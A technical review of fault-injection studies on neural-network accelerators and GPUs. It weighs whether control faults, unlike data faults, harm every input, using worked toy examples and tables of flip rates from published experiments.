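In the experiment, errors in both the instruction buffer and the data buffers caused wrong results, but only errors in the instruction buffer caused stalls. Of the instruction faults that led to stalls, 55.9% hit instructions that move data. For YOLO, a network that locates objects in pictures, a single error changed the result in 48.75% of cases when it was in the weight buffer, 56.95% in the activation buffer and 6.35% in the bias buffer.

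The stalls fit the claim, because a run that never returns a result fails regardless of the image. The data-buffer figures show that many data errors do no harm, but they are averages over runs, so they cannot show that the effect of a data fault depends on the input. The instruction faults that let the run finish matter most for the claim, but the experiment did not compare their effects across images.

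Xu, Zhu and colleagues had already found, in *Persistent Fault Analysis of Neural Networks on FPGA-based Acceleration System* (2020), that stalls and early terminations have the largest effect on the reliability of such a system. They traced most of these failures to the instruction memory, the control unit and the direct memory access unit, which moves data. Their follow-up, *Reliability Evaluation and Analysis of FPGA-Based Neural Network Acceleration System* (2021), confirmed the finding. The code for both papers runs on the same circuit board and with the same four networks that Sraw and Deepak used. The abstracts of the two earlier papers do not mention the input, so Sraw and Deepak's addition is the claim about inputs. Their text still has unfinished passages.

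The 2020 abstract also reports that faults in the control parts cause a "moderate" loss of accuracy when the run finishes. A control fault that ruined every answer would cause a very large loss. But a moderate average could still come from a few ruinous faults among many harmless ones, so this is only weak evidence that the claim goes too far.

### Four control faults in the small network

The network with two inputs and two classes is small enough to test the claim directly. It computes score A as ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 8) and score B as ReLU(−2x₁ + 4x₂ + 5). An accelerator needs several control structures to compute these scores. Address generators find the weights and biases and choose where to write the scores, a loop counter makes each neuron add up two products, and an instruction applies ReLU. The next table shows the scores A / B when one of these steps goes wrong but all the stored numbers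 are correct.

| Control fault | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | (2, 6) | (4, 1) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 17 | 0 / 3 | 5 / 15 | 4 / 25 | 5 / 1 | |
| Output addresses swapped | 17 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 15 / 5 | 25 / 4 | 1 / 5 | 100% |
| Bias addresses swapped | 8 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 18 / 2 | 17 / 12 | 18 / 0 | 80% |
| Loop one step short | 0 / 5 | 0 / 3 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 20% |
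| ReLU instruction skipped | −5 / 17 | −5 / 3 | 5 / 15 | 4 / 25 | 5 / 1 | 0% |

Only the swapped output addresses behave as Sraw and Deepak expect, and even this result depends on there being just two classes. If the same fault swapped the scores for "3" and "8" in a digit classifier, it would change the answer only for images that the undamaged network classifies as "3" or "8", about a fifth of all images.

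The loop that ends one step early drops the x₂ terms from both sums. For (1, 0), those terms are zero, so the fault causes no error. For (0, 3), score B falls from 17 to 5 but is still higher than score A. For (2, 6), B's lead shrinks from 21 to 1. Only (3, 4) changes class, because B's score falls to 0 while A's is 1. With whole-number inputs, the damaged network outputs A when x₁ is at least 3 and B otherwise, so the fault changes the class exactly when x₁ is at least 3 and the undamaged network outputs B.

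Skipping ReLU leaves two negative sums in place, but a negative score cannot exceed a positive one. The fault would be masked for these inputs and for every other pair of non-negative whole numbers, because at least one of each pair's two sums is positive. In an earlier layer, the same missing instruction could cause large errors, because the next layer would multiply the negative values by its weights.

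These examples contradict the second premise. A wrong address or a missing loop step produces a wrong number, and ReLU, rounding and the margin affect it as they would an error from a broken adder. The premise does hold for stalls and for errors that occur after the last arithmetic step.

### How much of the computation a control fault reaches

The first premise, that control structures serve every operation, is true of only some of them. *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management and Control* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, 2023) examines three GPU units that every instruction passes through. The fetch unit loads the instruction, the decoder translates it into signals, and the scheduler distributes the work among threads (parallel strands of computation). The study simulated the circuits of these units in an open-source GPU model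 and injected all 50,044 possible stuck-at faults, one at a time, while the GPU executed instructions from 14 programs.

| Unit | Never triggered | Removed inside the unit | GPU hangs | Error reaches the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | 35.9% | 30.0% | 3.6% | 30.5% |
| Fetch unit | 26.9% | 24.5% | 1.2% | 47.4% |
| Decoder | 26.0% | 22.2% | 2.5% | 49.3% |

Even in these units, about half to two thirds of the faults had no effect outside the unit. Whether a fault is masked in this way depends more on the program than on the image, because the signals that trigger a fault here come from instructions. An ordinary classifier executes the same instructions for every image, so if one image triggers a fault in the decoder, the next one normally does too. This is the best argument for Sraw and Deepak's position, but it doesn't distinguish control faults from data faults, because a flipped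 weight is also present for every image.

In a second step, the researchers used a real NVIDIA GPU to reproduce the errors that had reached the software. They injected more than 165,000 errors into 15 programs, including the image classifier LeNet and a version of YOLO. On average, 84.2% of the errors crashed the program or changed its output. For LeNet and YOLO, the share was close to 100% for most types of error.

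The outcome depended on which control function failed. When the error changed an instruction's operation, registers or built-in constants, 87% to 95% of runs crashed, nearly always because the program tried to use forbidden memory or an illegal instruction. Errors that wrongly switched threads on or off changed the output without a warning in 61% of cases when they affected single threads and 54% when they affected groups of threads. Programs that don't use the memory shared between threads masked every error in instructions that write to it.

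The figures near 100% come close to Sraw and Deepak's claim, but the test counts any difference in the output and doesn't show how often the predicted class would change. The results are also for whole programs, not separate images. A disabled thread, for example, leaves a few activations uncalculated, and their memory cells keep whatever they contained before. If the cells contain zeros and the correct activations are also zero, there is no error. If they contain activations from the previous image, the result depends on both images.

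Engineers who model accelerators sometimes sort registers into three groups to account for differences in how far an error can spread: data registers, local control registers and global control registers. A local control register might indicate whether one multiplier's next activation is valid. If it is wrong, one or a few products are wrong, and later layers may remove the error like any other. A global control register might contain the number of rows in a layer or the address where the layer's weights begin, so an error there can affect the whole layer. Sraw and Deepak's first premise describes only the global group.

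### Flipping every bit of a compiled classifier

In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) compared faults in instructions with faults in weights on AMD-Xilinx's DPU, a commercial accelerator that runs on FPGAs. They used a digit classifier with 8-bit numbers, compiled into a 5.8-kilobyte file that contains the weights and biases, the instructions for each layer, configuration values, and names that the driver software looks up. They flipped each of the file's roughly 47,000 bits in turn, loaded the damaged file onto the board, and tested it with 10,000 images. Many flips froze the board so badly that a second small computer had to cut its power and restart it.

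A failure counted as severe if the program aborted, the system locked up, or the accuracy fell by at least a fifth of its original value of 93.12%.

| Part of the file | Size in bytes | Bits whose flip caused a severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 568 | 0.33% |
| Instructions, first convolutional layer | 912 | 22.16% |
| Instructions, second convolutional layer | 448 | 34.51% |
| Instructions, fully connected layer | 312 | 34.38% |

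A flipped instruction bit was about 70 to 100 times as likely to cause a severe failure as a flipped bit in a weight or bias. This is strong evidence that control faults are more dangerous, but it doesn't show that they harm all inputs alike. At least about two thirds of the instruction bits caused no severe failure when flipped. Gongye and Fei observed that each instruction seems to handle only a small segment of a layer.

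Their results are evidence that the effect of some control faults depends on the input. In the whole file, 14.9% of the flips lowered the accuracy by less than a fifth. The weights and biases make up only 9.8% of the file, so even if every bit in them had this mild effect, more than 2,300 bits elsewhere must have had it too. With any one of these bits flipped, the network still classified more than 74% of all images correctly but misclassified some that it had classified correctly before, so the effect of the fault depended on the image.

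Some of these bits may belong to numbers that the compiler placed among the instructions. One candidate is the scaling factor by which the chip divides each layer's sums. Gongye and Fei could not read the DPU's secret instruction format, so they compiled many networks with the same structure and compared the files. The instructions differed exactly when the scaling factors did. TorchScript, a file format for running networks on ordinary processors, stores the scaling factors next to the weights.

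A flipped bit in a scaling factor is therefore a control fault on the DPU and a data fault in TorchScript, but it can ruin the result on both. If the top bit of the factor 134 flips, the chip divides by 6 instead. The results are then about 22 times too large, and most of them end up at one of the two limits of the 8-bit range. In a test on ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, flipping the top bit of a layer's scaling factor reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing for more than half of the layers.

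The share of dangerous instruction bits also depends on the platform. In the TorchScript version of the same digit classifier, about 89% of the flips in the file's header, which is part of the code, caused severe failures. Gongye and Fei explain that an interpreter has to read TorchScript, a high-level language, so a damaged character usually stops the program at once. This makes its control faults easier to notice. TorchScript had more failures overall, but only 0.1% of its flips caused a severe loss of accuracy, compared with 4.5% on the DPU.

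### Addresses, shapes and start signals

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an accelerator on an FPGA in *Reliability Exploration of System-on-Chip with Multi-bit-width Accelerator...*. Its registers for each layer's settings are global control in the sense above. The researchers flipped the bits of these registers one at a time before the calculation started, and ran the digit classifier LeNet-5 on 100 images. The table shows the results for the convolutional layers.

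| Register | Runs with a wrong class | Runs that never finished |
|---|---|---|
| Start address of the weights | 69.8% | 0% |
| Start address of the activations | 75.5% | 0% |
| Start address of the output | 77.5% | 0% |
| Shape of the activations | 76.8% | 16.9% |
| Padding, step width and filter size | 28.6% | 65.0% |
| Start signal | 0% | 100% |
| Completion signal | 0% | 100% |

The team also flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and tested each flip on the same 100 images. In the 8-bit version of the network, only 407 of 49,176,000 runs gave a wrong class, or about one in 120,000. Each weight bit matters more in versions that stored some weights with 2 or 4 bits, but the share of runs with a wrong class stayed below 1.5% for every bit position in every layer.

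The start and completion signals fit Sraw and Deepak's claim, because flipping them stopped the run every time. The evidence from the address registers is less clear. Faults there gave a wrong class in about 70% to 78% of runs, compared with about 90% for random guessing, so a good number of runs still gave the right class. Cheng and colleagues did not split the results by image, so their figures don't show whether the same address bit caused errors on some images but not others.

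### Faults in the circuit itself

Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, did count how many images each fault affected. They also used the DPU, but flipped bits in the FPGA's configuration memory, which defines the accelerator's wiring and logic. A wrong bit there changes the circuit until the memory is reloaded, so it acts like a permanent fault. The team tested 14 image classifiers with the same 5,000 random faults and ran 500 photographs with each fault.

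| Effect of the fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Output identical for all 500 images | 86.07% |
| Only the confidence changed | 0.28% |
| 1 to 50 images changed class | 5.92% |
| More than 50 images changed class | 6.61% |
| The device halted or crashed | 1.12% |

The faults in the third row are all input-dependent, since each left the class of at least 450 images unchanged. They make up nearly half of the faults that changed any class. The fourth row may contain faults that changed the class of every image as well as faults that changed the class of only 51.

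AMD keeps the DPU's design secret, so the results are grouped by type of circuit element rather than by control and data. Among faults in lookup tables, the small memories that FPGAs use to implement logic, 11.4% changed the class of up to 50 images and 3.3% changed more. Among faults in the connections between elements, 3.9% changed the class of up to 50 images and 13.2% changed more.

A point in *Soft Error Mitigation for Deep Convolution Neural Network on FPGA Accelerators* by Li, Ge and colleagues may explain the contrast. A lookup table stores the correct output for every combination of its input bits, so a single flipped bit corrupts only one entry and causes a wrong answer only when that combination occurs. A broken connection can distort every signal that should pass through it. Control and arithmetic circuits both contain lookup tables and connections, so a lookup-table fault can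 be hard to trigger in either.

### Data faults that harm nearly every input

The claim that faults in data harm only some inputs also has exceptions. A flipped exponent bit in a 32-bit weight can make a network give the same answer for nearly every image. In the small network, the wrong bias of 120 changed the class of four of the five inputs.

Narrow number formats make such faults rarer but do not rule them out. In the digit classifier that Gongye and Fei tested, the weights were robust, but the chip also adds a bias to each of the ten class scores for every image. Flipping one of the top two bits of these biases sharply reduced accuracy, to 46.28% in the worst case. No later layer can shrink an error in a final score, so the predicted class changes if the error overcomes the margin.

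### Control that depends on the data

In an ordinary classifier, the image doesn't change the order of the operations, but it can affect whether an instruction takes effect. GPUs do this with predicates, yes/no flags that switch an instruction on or off. For example, a program could implement ReLU by comparing each sum with zero and setting a flag if the sum is negative. The next instruction, which overwrites the sum with 0, takes effect only if the flag is set.

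Suppose the flag for neuron A in the small network is stuck at "yes", so that score A is always 0. The fault makes no difference to (0, 3) and (1, 0), where score A is 0 anyway. It changes score A to 0 for (3, 4) and (2, 6), but B wins there with or without the fault. Only (4, 1) changes class, because B now wins 1 to 0. Although the flag is a control signal, whether its stuck value is wrong depends on the input, as with a stuck bit in a multiplier.

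Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues included errors of this type in their GPU test. Flipping the predicates silently changed the output in 38% of cases on average, with large differences between programs. Programs with many branches, or with conditions that limit which threads run, had the most silent errors. Crashes were more common in programs where the flags affected memory addresses or thread coordination.

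In some accelerators, the data influences control more directly. A design with zero-skipping checks each activation and skips the multiplication if the activation is 0. If a fault makes the checking circuit always signal zero, the chip also skips nonzero products, and each skipped product causes an error as large as the product itself. An image whose activations at that point really are zero is unaffected. If the fault makes the circuit never signal zero, a simple design only runs slower, because multiplying by 0 gives the same result as skipping.

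Networks with early exits stop after a few layers if one class already has a clear lead. A fault in the instructions for the later layers cannot affect images that stop earlier, which tend to be the easy ones. A fault in the comparison that triggers the exit might make difficult images stop too early and leave the easy ones unaffected. The router of a mixture-of-experts model similarly determines which instructions and weights a token uses, so a fault in one expert's weights or instructions has no direct effect on tokens that go to other experts. In both designs, the effect of a control fault also depends on the input because the input determines which instructions run.

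### The number and size of the wrong values

The number of wrong values and the size of their errors may predict the harm better than whether the fault is in control or data. This would explain the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured. A flipped bit in a weight changes only that weight, by at most 128 in an 8-bit format. A flipped bit in the start address of the weights makes the chip read from the wrong place for the whole layer, so thousands of weights can be wrong.

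A neuron sums its inputs, so the effect of wrong activations depends on how many there are and whether they change the sum in the same direction. If 100 wrong activations each change the sum by 0.4, the total change is 40 when they all act in the same direction. When their signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about √100 × 0.4 = 4. A fault that always pushes values the same way, such as a stuck bit, is therefore more harmful than the same number of random errors.

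The simulations by Li, Ge and colleagues separate this effect from the type of hardware, because all of their faults are in data structures. They tested 8-bit versions of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Changing a single weight or activation in ResNet-20 by 128, the largest error they considered, hardly affected its accuracy. When they put the same error into one of the units that multiply and add, accuracy fell dramatically. In an array of 128 units, for example, each unit computes one in every 128 outputs of a layer, so one broken unit can corrupt many activations for every image.

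The size and sign of the errors mattered as much as their number. Errors in the lower four bits did no noticeable damage, even several at once. Large positive errors caused almost all of the accuracy loss. Raising about one in 6,000 outputs of the convolutional layers by 128 cut the accuracy of two of the networks from more than 92% to about 70%. With random outputs set to zero instead, ResNet-20 stayed above 90% until about one output in 30 was wrong. Zeros are common in these networks, and setting an activation to zero can never change it by more than its own size.

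On this view, the input matters most for faults of medium strength. A fault that changes a few values slightly is masked for nearly every image. A fault that replaces most of a layer or adds an enormous number changes the classification of nearly every image, except those already in the class that the faulty network tends to output. Between these extremes, the error is about as large as typical margins, so the outcome depends on the image. Control faults are more often strong because one wrong setting can affect a whole layer, which is probably the pattern Sraw and Deepak saw.

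The number and size of the errors are not enough to predict whether the class changes, though. Skipping ReLU in the small network changes two of the ten final sums by 5, but no class changes because the errors affect only the losing scores. Swapping the output addresses reverses every answer without changing any score. A stall produces no wrong values to count. None of these experiments compared the two predictors on the same faults, so the evidence for number and size comes from comparing different studies and from the arithmetic.

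Counting the affected images is practical because it requires no knowledge of the circuit. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, disturbed a commercial accelerator with short electromagnetic pulses while it ran image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Intel has not published the chip's layout, and the researchers could not read its internal state. At the most sensitive spots, 18% to 31% of the pulses reduced accuracy to below 5%, and the damage lasted until the researchers reloaded the network. Other pulses had no measurable effect, caused a slight loss of accuracy or made the device hang.

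Pulses on an idle chip with a network already loaded caused the lasting collapse at similar rates, so they must have changed something stored on the chip, possibly weights, instructions or settings. The faulty chip then misclassified at least 95% of images.

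## How many faults depend on the input

Sraw and Deepak also reported that more than 90% of single errors in their accelerator were masked, although errors in YOLO's weight and activation buffers were harmful far more often. They noticed that some errors affected the results for only some inputs, but did not say what proportion.

The proportion of input-dependent faults can be calculated over all faults or over critical faults, and their share of critical inferences can also be calculated. In the table of four faults and five inputs for the small network, two faults are input-dependent, which is 50% of all faults. One fault never changed a class, so the same two are 67% of the three critical faults. The critical faults changed ten classifications in total, and the two input-dependent faults caused five of them, or 50% of the critical inferences. These three percentages can differ much more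 in a real network.

### Critical faults in eleven networks

The best published data come from tables by Bellarmino and colleagues. Each table covers about 16,640 random weight faults and 10,000 images. The tables include six networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs and five that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, all with 32-bit floating-point weights.

The published counts do not include the flip rate of each fault, but they are enough to calculate the average for the critical faults:

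average flip rate of a critical fault = share of critical inferences / share of critical faults

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio is 2.46% / 4.96%, or about 50%. The last column of the next table gives this ratio for each network.

| Network | Images | Critical faults | Share of all faults | Critical inferences | Average flip rate of a critical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 826 | 5.0% | 2.46% | 50% |
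| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 819 | 4.9% | 2.18% | 44% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 894 | 5.4% | 2.29% | 43% |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 1,614 | 9.7% | 2.49% | 26% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 1,158 | 7.0% | 0.34% | 5% |
| ResNet9 | MNIST | 527 | 3.2% | 2.78% | 88% |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | 581 | 3.5% | 2.55% | 73% |
| VGG16 | MNIST | 555 | 3.3% | 2.36% | 71% |
| VGG11 | MNIST | 661 | 4.0% | 2.33% | 59% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 484 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 5% |

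The table leaves out ResNet9 on CIFAR-10, because its published shares of changed and unchanged runs add up to more than 100%.

By the strict definition, nearly all of these critical faults are probably input-dependent, because even a damaged network that gives the same answer for every image has a flip rate of only about 90%. The highest average in the table, 88%, is close to that limit. By this definition, between 3% and 10% of the faults probably depend on the input, and the rest changed no classification.

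The share also depends on which faults a study includes. Bellarmino and colleagues call their faults stuck-at faults, but each one inverts the bit it hits. Half of all possible stuck-at faults in the weights hold a bit at its correct value and so have no effect. If those are included, the critical share for ResNet18 is about 2.5%, half the figure in the table.

### Two groups behind the average

Another result from Bellarmino and colleagues shows that the share of images whose class changes varies between critical faults, even though it averages 50%. They compared how many critical faults were exposed by a small random set of images and by an equally large set of images that are difficult for the network. The figures for random images are averages over five sets.

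| Network | Images | Size of each set | Critical faults | Found with random images | Found with difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 211 | 826 | 496 | 822 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 177 | 819 | 518 | 795 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 894 | 510 | 891 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 1,421 | 1,614 | 907 | 1,122 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 2,532 | 1,158 | 742 | 1,151 |
| ResNet9 | MNIST | 36 | 527 | 518 | 527 |
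| ResNet18 | MNIST | 29 | 581 | 483 | 581 |
| VGG16 | MNIST | 27 | 555 | 515 | 551 |
| VGG11 | MNIST | 22 | 661 | 511 | 659 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 84 | 484 | 297 | 346 |

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 211 random images missed 330 of the 826 critical faults. If a fault changes the class of 2% of all images, the probability that it changes none of 211 random ones is 0.98²¹¹, or about 1.4%. If all 826 faults changed the class of at least 2% of images, the random images should have missed at most about 12. So at least about 320 of the critical faults, or nearly two fifths, must change the class of fewer than 2% of images.

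Faults with flip rates below 2% contribute very little to the total harm. The critical inferences of ResNet18 add up to what 409 faults would cause if each changed the class of every image. About 320 critical faults have flip rates below 2%, and together they contribute less than 6.5 to that number. The other 500 or so critical faults contribute the remaining 403, so they change the class of about 80% of the images on average. The overall average of 50% therefore combines one group that averages about 80% with another below 2%. If 90% is the highest possible flip rate, at most about a quarter of the faults in the first group can have flip rates of 50% or less.

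This also explains how a few faults can cause most of the wrong classifications while many critical faults cause almost none. In the ResNet18 experiment, the strong group makes up about 3% of all faults and causes about 98% or more of the critical inferences. The mild group makes up at least 2% of all faults and causes the rest. Turco and colleagues found a similar split in ResNet-20, where easy-to-detect faults showed up on about 80% of images and hard-to-detect faults on one image in 400.

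The strong group probably consists of flips in the top exponent bit. A random flip has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit, so about 520 of the 16,640 faults should do so. In seven of the ten rows above, the random images exposed between 483 and 518 critical faults, although the networks and set sizes differ. In these networks, a few dozen random images seem to expose the flips in the top exponent bit and little else. Geissler and colleagues likewise found that this bit accounts for nearly all changed classes when a fault hits a weight in ResNet-50. Such flips would also explain why the share of critical inferences is between 2.2% and 2.8% for every network in the table except LeNet.

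The number of mild faults varies much more. ResNet9 on MNIST has almost none, since 36 random images exposed 518 of its 527 critical faults. MobileNetV2 has the most. A set of 1,421 random images missed 707 of its critical faults, but a set that size would miss a fault that changes the class of 30 images in 10,000 only about 1% of the time. At least 43% of MobileNetV2's critical faults must therefore change the class of fewer than 30 images.

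The number of critical faults also depends on the kind of image. If about 520 faults hit the top exponent bit, ResNet18 has roughly 300 other critical faults with the photographs but only about 60 with the digits. The undamaged network classifies 99.63% of the digits and 93.52% of the photographs correctly, so it probably makes fewer close decisions on the digits. A mild fault can change the class only when the decision is close.

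LeNet is different because it has hardly any strong faults. On CIFAR-10, it has as many critical inferences as 57 faults would cause if each changed the classification of every image, so at most about 70 of its 1,158 critical faults can have flip rates of 80% or more. At least 35% of the critical faults change the classification of fewer than 15 images in 10,000. The activation function may explain this. The original LeNet uses one with a fixed upper limit, which would cut an enormous error down to an ordinary size, while the ReLU function in the newer networks has no upper limit.

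### Difficult images and mild faults

To measure how difficult an image is, Bellarmino and colleagues mainly use a number called EL2N. The undamaged network's scores are first converted into probabilities. EL2N is then the length of the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer, which has 1 for the true class and 0 for all the others:

EL2N = √( Σ (probability of class − 1 if it is the true class, 0 otherwise)² )

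An image has an EL2N of 0 if the network classifies it correctly with complete certainty, 0.71 if the true class ties exactly with one rival, and 1.41 if the network is completely certain of a wrong class. Values near the middle of this range therefore indicate close decisions, and the difficult images in the table come from that band.

For ResNet18, 211 difficult images, about 2% of the test set, exposed 822 of the 826 critical faults. The result held for four other random lists of faults, where the difficult images exposed between 99.3% and 99.9% of the critical faults, while equally large random sets of images exposed between 59% and 65%.

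Strong faults change the class of most images, so almost any set of images exposes them. The 326 additional faults that the difficult images exposed are mostly mild, and they mainly affect images for which two classes nearly tie. Bellarmino and colleagues also found that the number of critical faults affecting each image was fairly even, except at certain values of EL2N, where some images were affected by many more. An ordinary photograph is thus vulnerable mainly to strong faults, while an image with a near tie is also vulnerable to mild ones. A similar cause may explain why Xue and colleagues found some inputs far more sensitive than others.

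Testing only difficult images can miss critical faults. For MobileNetV2, testing with 1,421 difficult images missed 492 critical faults, and finding every critical fault took the most difficult 53% of the test set. For LeNet on MNIST, the 901 most difficult digits exposed only 436 of the 484 critical faults. The other 48 changed the class only of easier digits. An image with a wider margin can be the only one whose class a particular fault changes, if the image produces a large enough activation at the damaged weight.

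Difficult images quickly reveal nearly all critical faults, but they overstate how often faults change the classification of ordinary images, because mild faults affect difficult images more. Bellarmino and colleagues recommend using random images to estimate how often the class changes.

### Exhaustive experiments and missing flip rates

Some experiments have produced enough data to count exactly how many faults depend on the input. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) injected every possible stuck-at fault in the weights of ResNet-20, more than 17 million, and ran 10,000 images for each fault. They did the same for the 141 million possible faults in MobileNetV2. The two experiments took about 37 and 54 days.

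For ResNet-20, a full table of faults and images would have about 171 billion entries, and counting the changed classes in each fault's row would give its flip rate. The goal of the study was to find how small a sample could replace the full test, so it reported the share of critical faults in each layer, not the flip rates.

Their comparison also shows the limits of a sample of about 16,640 faults. A sample of this size drawn from the whole of ResNet-20 contains only 27 faults in the first layer. The average error margin for individual layers was 1.57 percentage points, although the sample size was chosen for a margin of one point. Bellarmino and colleagues' samples can therefore be used to estimate the share of critical faults in a whole network, but they are weak evidence of which layers contain the input-dependent ones.

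The term "failure rate" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to runs or to faults. In the abstract of *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues define it as the percentage of wrong predictions that faults cause, but in the introduction they define it as the percentage of injected faults that lead to wrong predictions. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the two definitions would give 2.46% and 5.0%. For LeNet, they would give 0.34% and 7.0%, which differ by a factor of about 20 because most of LeNet's critical faults cause wrong predictions on very few images.

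### Faults in temporary values

Flip rates are harder to obtain for activations than for weights. Bires and colleagues choose the image and the activation together, so even their exhaustive test of ResNet8 does not show whether the same location is dangerous for many images or only a few. Geissler and colleagues tested 500 sets of weight faults on 1,000 images each, enough to estimate a flip rate for each set, but they tested each of their 100,000 sets of activation faults on only one image.

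Jonckers and colleagues also drew a new fault for each run, but their results suggest that many faults in the 32-bit accumulators depend on the input. These registers, which hold a running sum for many clock cycles, were the most dangerous in their simulated accelerator. For LeNet, a bit flip in one changed the class in at most about 2.5% of runs on handwritten digits, but in up to 30% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

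Jonckers and colleagues think the difference comes from training. The network classified 98.6% of the digits correctly but only 70.8% of the photographs, which leaves it a smaller margin for error on the photographs. If they are right, many of these flips cause errors about as large as that margin, which change the class of some images but not others. The evidence is indirect, because the two versions of the network also have different weights.

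### Faults in the hardware itself

Faults in the weights are only some of the faults a chip can have. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the registers of two GPUs while they ran LeNet and AlexNet. The registers hold memory addresses as well as numbers, and most of the faults stopped the program:

| Network and GPU | Run crashed or hung | Class changed | Scores changed, same class | Same output |
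|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, small embedded GPU | 74.76% | 2.73% | 10.01% | 12.48% |
| LeNet, desktop GPU | 64.07% | 0.51% | 16.51% | 18.90% |
| AlexNet, desktop GPU | 63.36% | 2.70% | 15.26% | 18.68% |

Among the faults that either stopped the run or changed the class, between 96% and 99% stopped the run. An ordinary classifier calculates the same addresses for every image, so most of these faults would probably stop the program whatever the input. Input-dependent faults may therefore be a small minority of the harmful faults in these registers if stopped runs count as harm, but the majority if only changed classes count.

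For LeNet, 91.56% of the faults in the floating-point units left the output identical, 3.96% stopped the run and 0.56% changed the class. Of the faults in the units for special functions such as square roots, 10.37% changed the class. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues tested only a subset of the images, so a fault counted as harmless might still affect the output for an image outside the subset. They also did not split the results by image.

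*Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) describes tests of every single stuck-at fault in the registers that one GPU thread uses, 10,496 in all, with LeNet-5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18. Like other hardware studies, it reports shares of faults for each component, but not how many images each fault affected.

Of the hardware studies, the one by Buccellato and colleagues comes closest to giving a distribution of flip rates. Nearly half of its critical faults had a flip rate of at most 10%, which is similar to the result for ResNet18's weights, where about two fifths of the critical faults are mild. But the two cutoffs differ, and Buccellato and colleagues put all faults with flip rates above 10% into one group, so their counts cannot show whether there is a gap between mild and strong faults.

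### What has not been measured

None of these experiments gives the share of control faults that depend on the input, but Gongye and Fei's test of a compiled classifier gives a rough lower limit of about 5%. At least 2,300 of the roughly 42,000 bits outside the weights and biases had a mild effect when flipped, although some of them may hold numbers rather than instructions. The true share could be much higher, because flips that lowered the accuracy further may also have left the classification of some images unchanged.

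The two groups in Bellarmino and colleagues' data may also be specific to the number format, because an 8-bit weight has no equivalent of the top exponent bit. Cheng and colleagues found that flipping bits in 8-bit weights very rarely changed the class, which suggests that the strong group may be nearly absent in that format. But they tested each flip on only 100 images, which would miss most faults that change the class for fewer than 1% of images.

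The images are at most 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten classes. Networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes may have more close decisions, because each image has many more possible wrong classes, and this would increase the number of mild faults. These networks also often have more weights, and one wrong weight among millions may matter less. In ResNet-20, which has only 268,346 parameters, 15.5% of the faults that Turco and colleagues injected were critical, about three times the share in the much larger ResNet18. But that comparison involves only two networks, and the even smaller LeNet does not fit the pattern.

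Even 10,000 images are too few to find every critical fault. When Bellarmino and colleagues added images in random order, they needed nearly the whole test set to find all the critical faults found with the full set. Some faults therefore change the class of only one or two images in 10,000, and others probably change only images outside the set.

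## Testing and protecting hardware when harm depends on the input

A test with a few random images finds faults that affect many inputs but misses most of those that affect few. If a fault changes the class of one image in a hundred, a test with ten random images misses it about 90% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904. Catching it with 95% probability takes about 300 random images. For a fault that affects one image in 10,000, it takes about 30,000.

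Measuring accuracy reveals even less. Suppose a healthy chip classifies 92% of images correctly, and a fault changes the classification of the same five images in a set of 10,000. Accuracy falls by at most 0.05 percentage points, while chance typically shifts the accuracy measured on a random set of 10,000 images by about 0.27 points. In conference slides, Moussa (2023) warns that faults can make a network misclassify improbable but critical cases without affecting its average accuracy.

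Factory testing is not enough. Kundu, Basu and colleagues (2021) note in *Special Session* that manufacturers generally discard safety-critical chips with permanent stuck-at faults, but ageing can cause new faults once a car is on the road. The chip therefore has to test itself periodically, using few enough images that it can soon resume normal operation.

### Images close to a tie

For the input (3, 1), the small two-class network scores A at 2 and B at 3. All four faults in the earlier table of faults and inputs change this answer, while each of the five inputs in that table exposes at most three.

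However, (3, 1) exposes only faults that raise A's score relative to B's. If a bit flip turns the weight 3 into 1, A's score falls to 0 and B still wins. The input (4, 1) exposes this fault because A normally leads 5 to 1 there, and the fault again reduces A's score to 0. A test set therefore needs inputs that produce close decisions with different winners. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and either class in a pair can be ahead.

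Some faults affect mainly one class. In one experiment, *Special Session* flipped the sign bits of 20 weights in a single column of the weight matrix. Accuracy fell when the column was one of the first ten and barely changed otherwise. Those ten columns hold the weights of the last layer's ten neurons, one for each class, so a fault in one column corrupts the score of one class. Test images far from that class might not reveal the damage.

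Kundu, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Functional Safety of Systolic Array-Based Deep Learning Hardware Accelerators*, chose test images for a chip similar to Google's Tensor Processing Unit, with a 256 × 256 grid of multiply-and-add units. Murphy (2024) summarizes the main results in *Safety Grading in DNNs*, a review on the chip industry website SemiWiki. The researchers injected faults that gave the accelerator a misclassification rate of 5%. Ten random images exposed 25% of these faults, while the ten images on which the network's top score was lowest exposed all of them.

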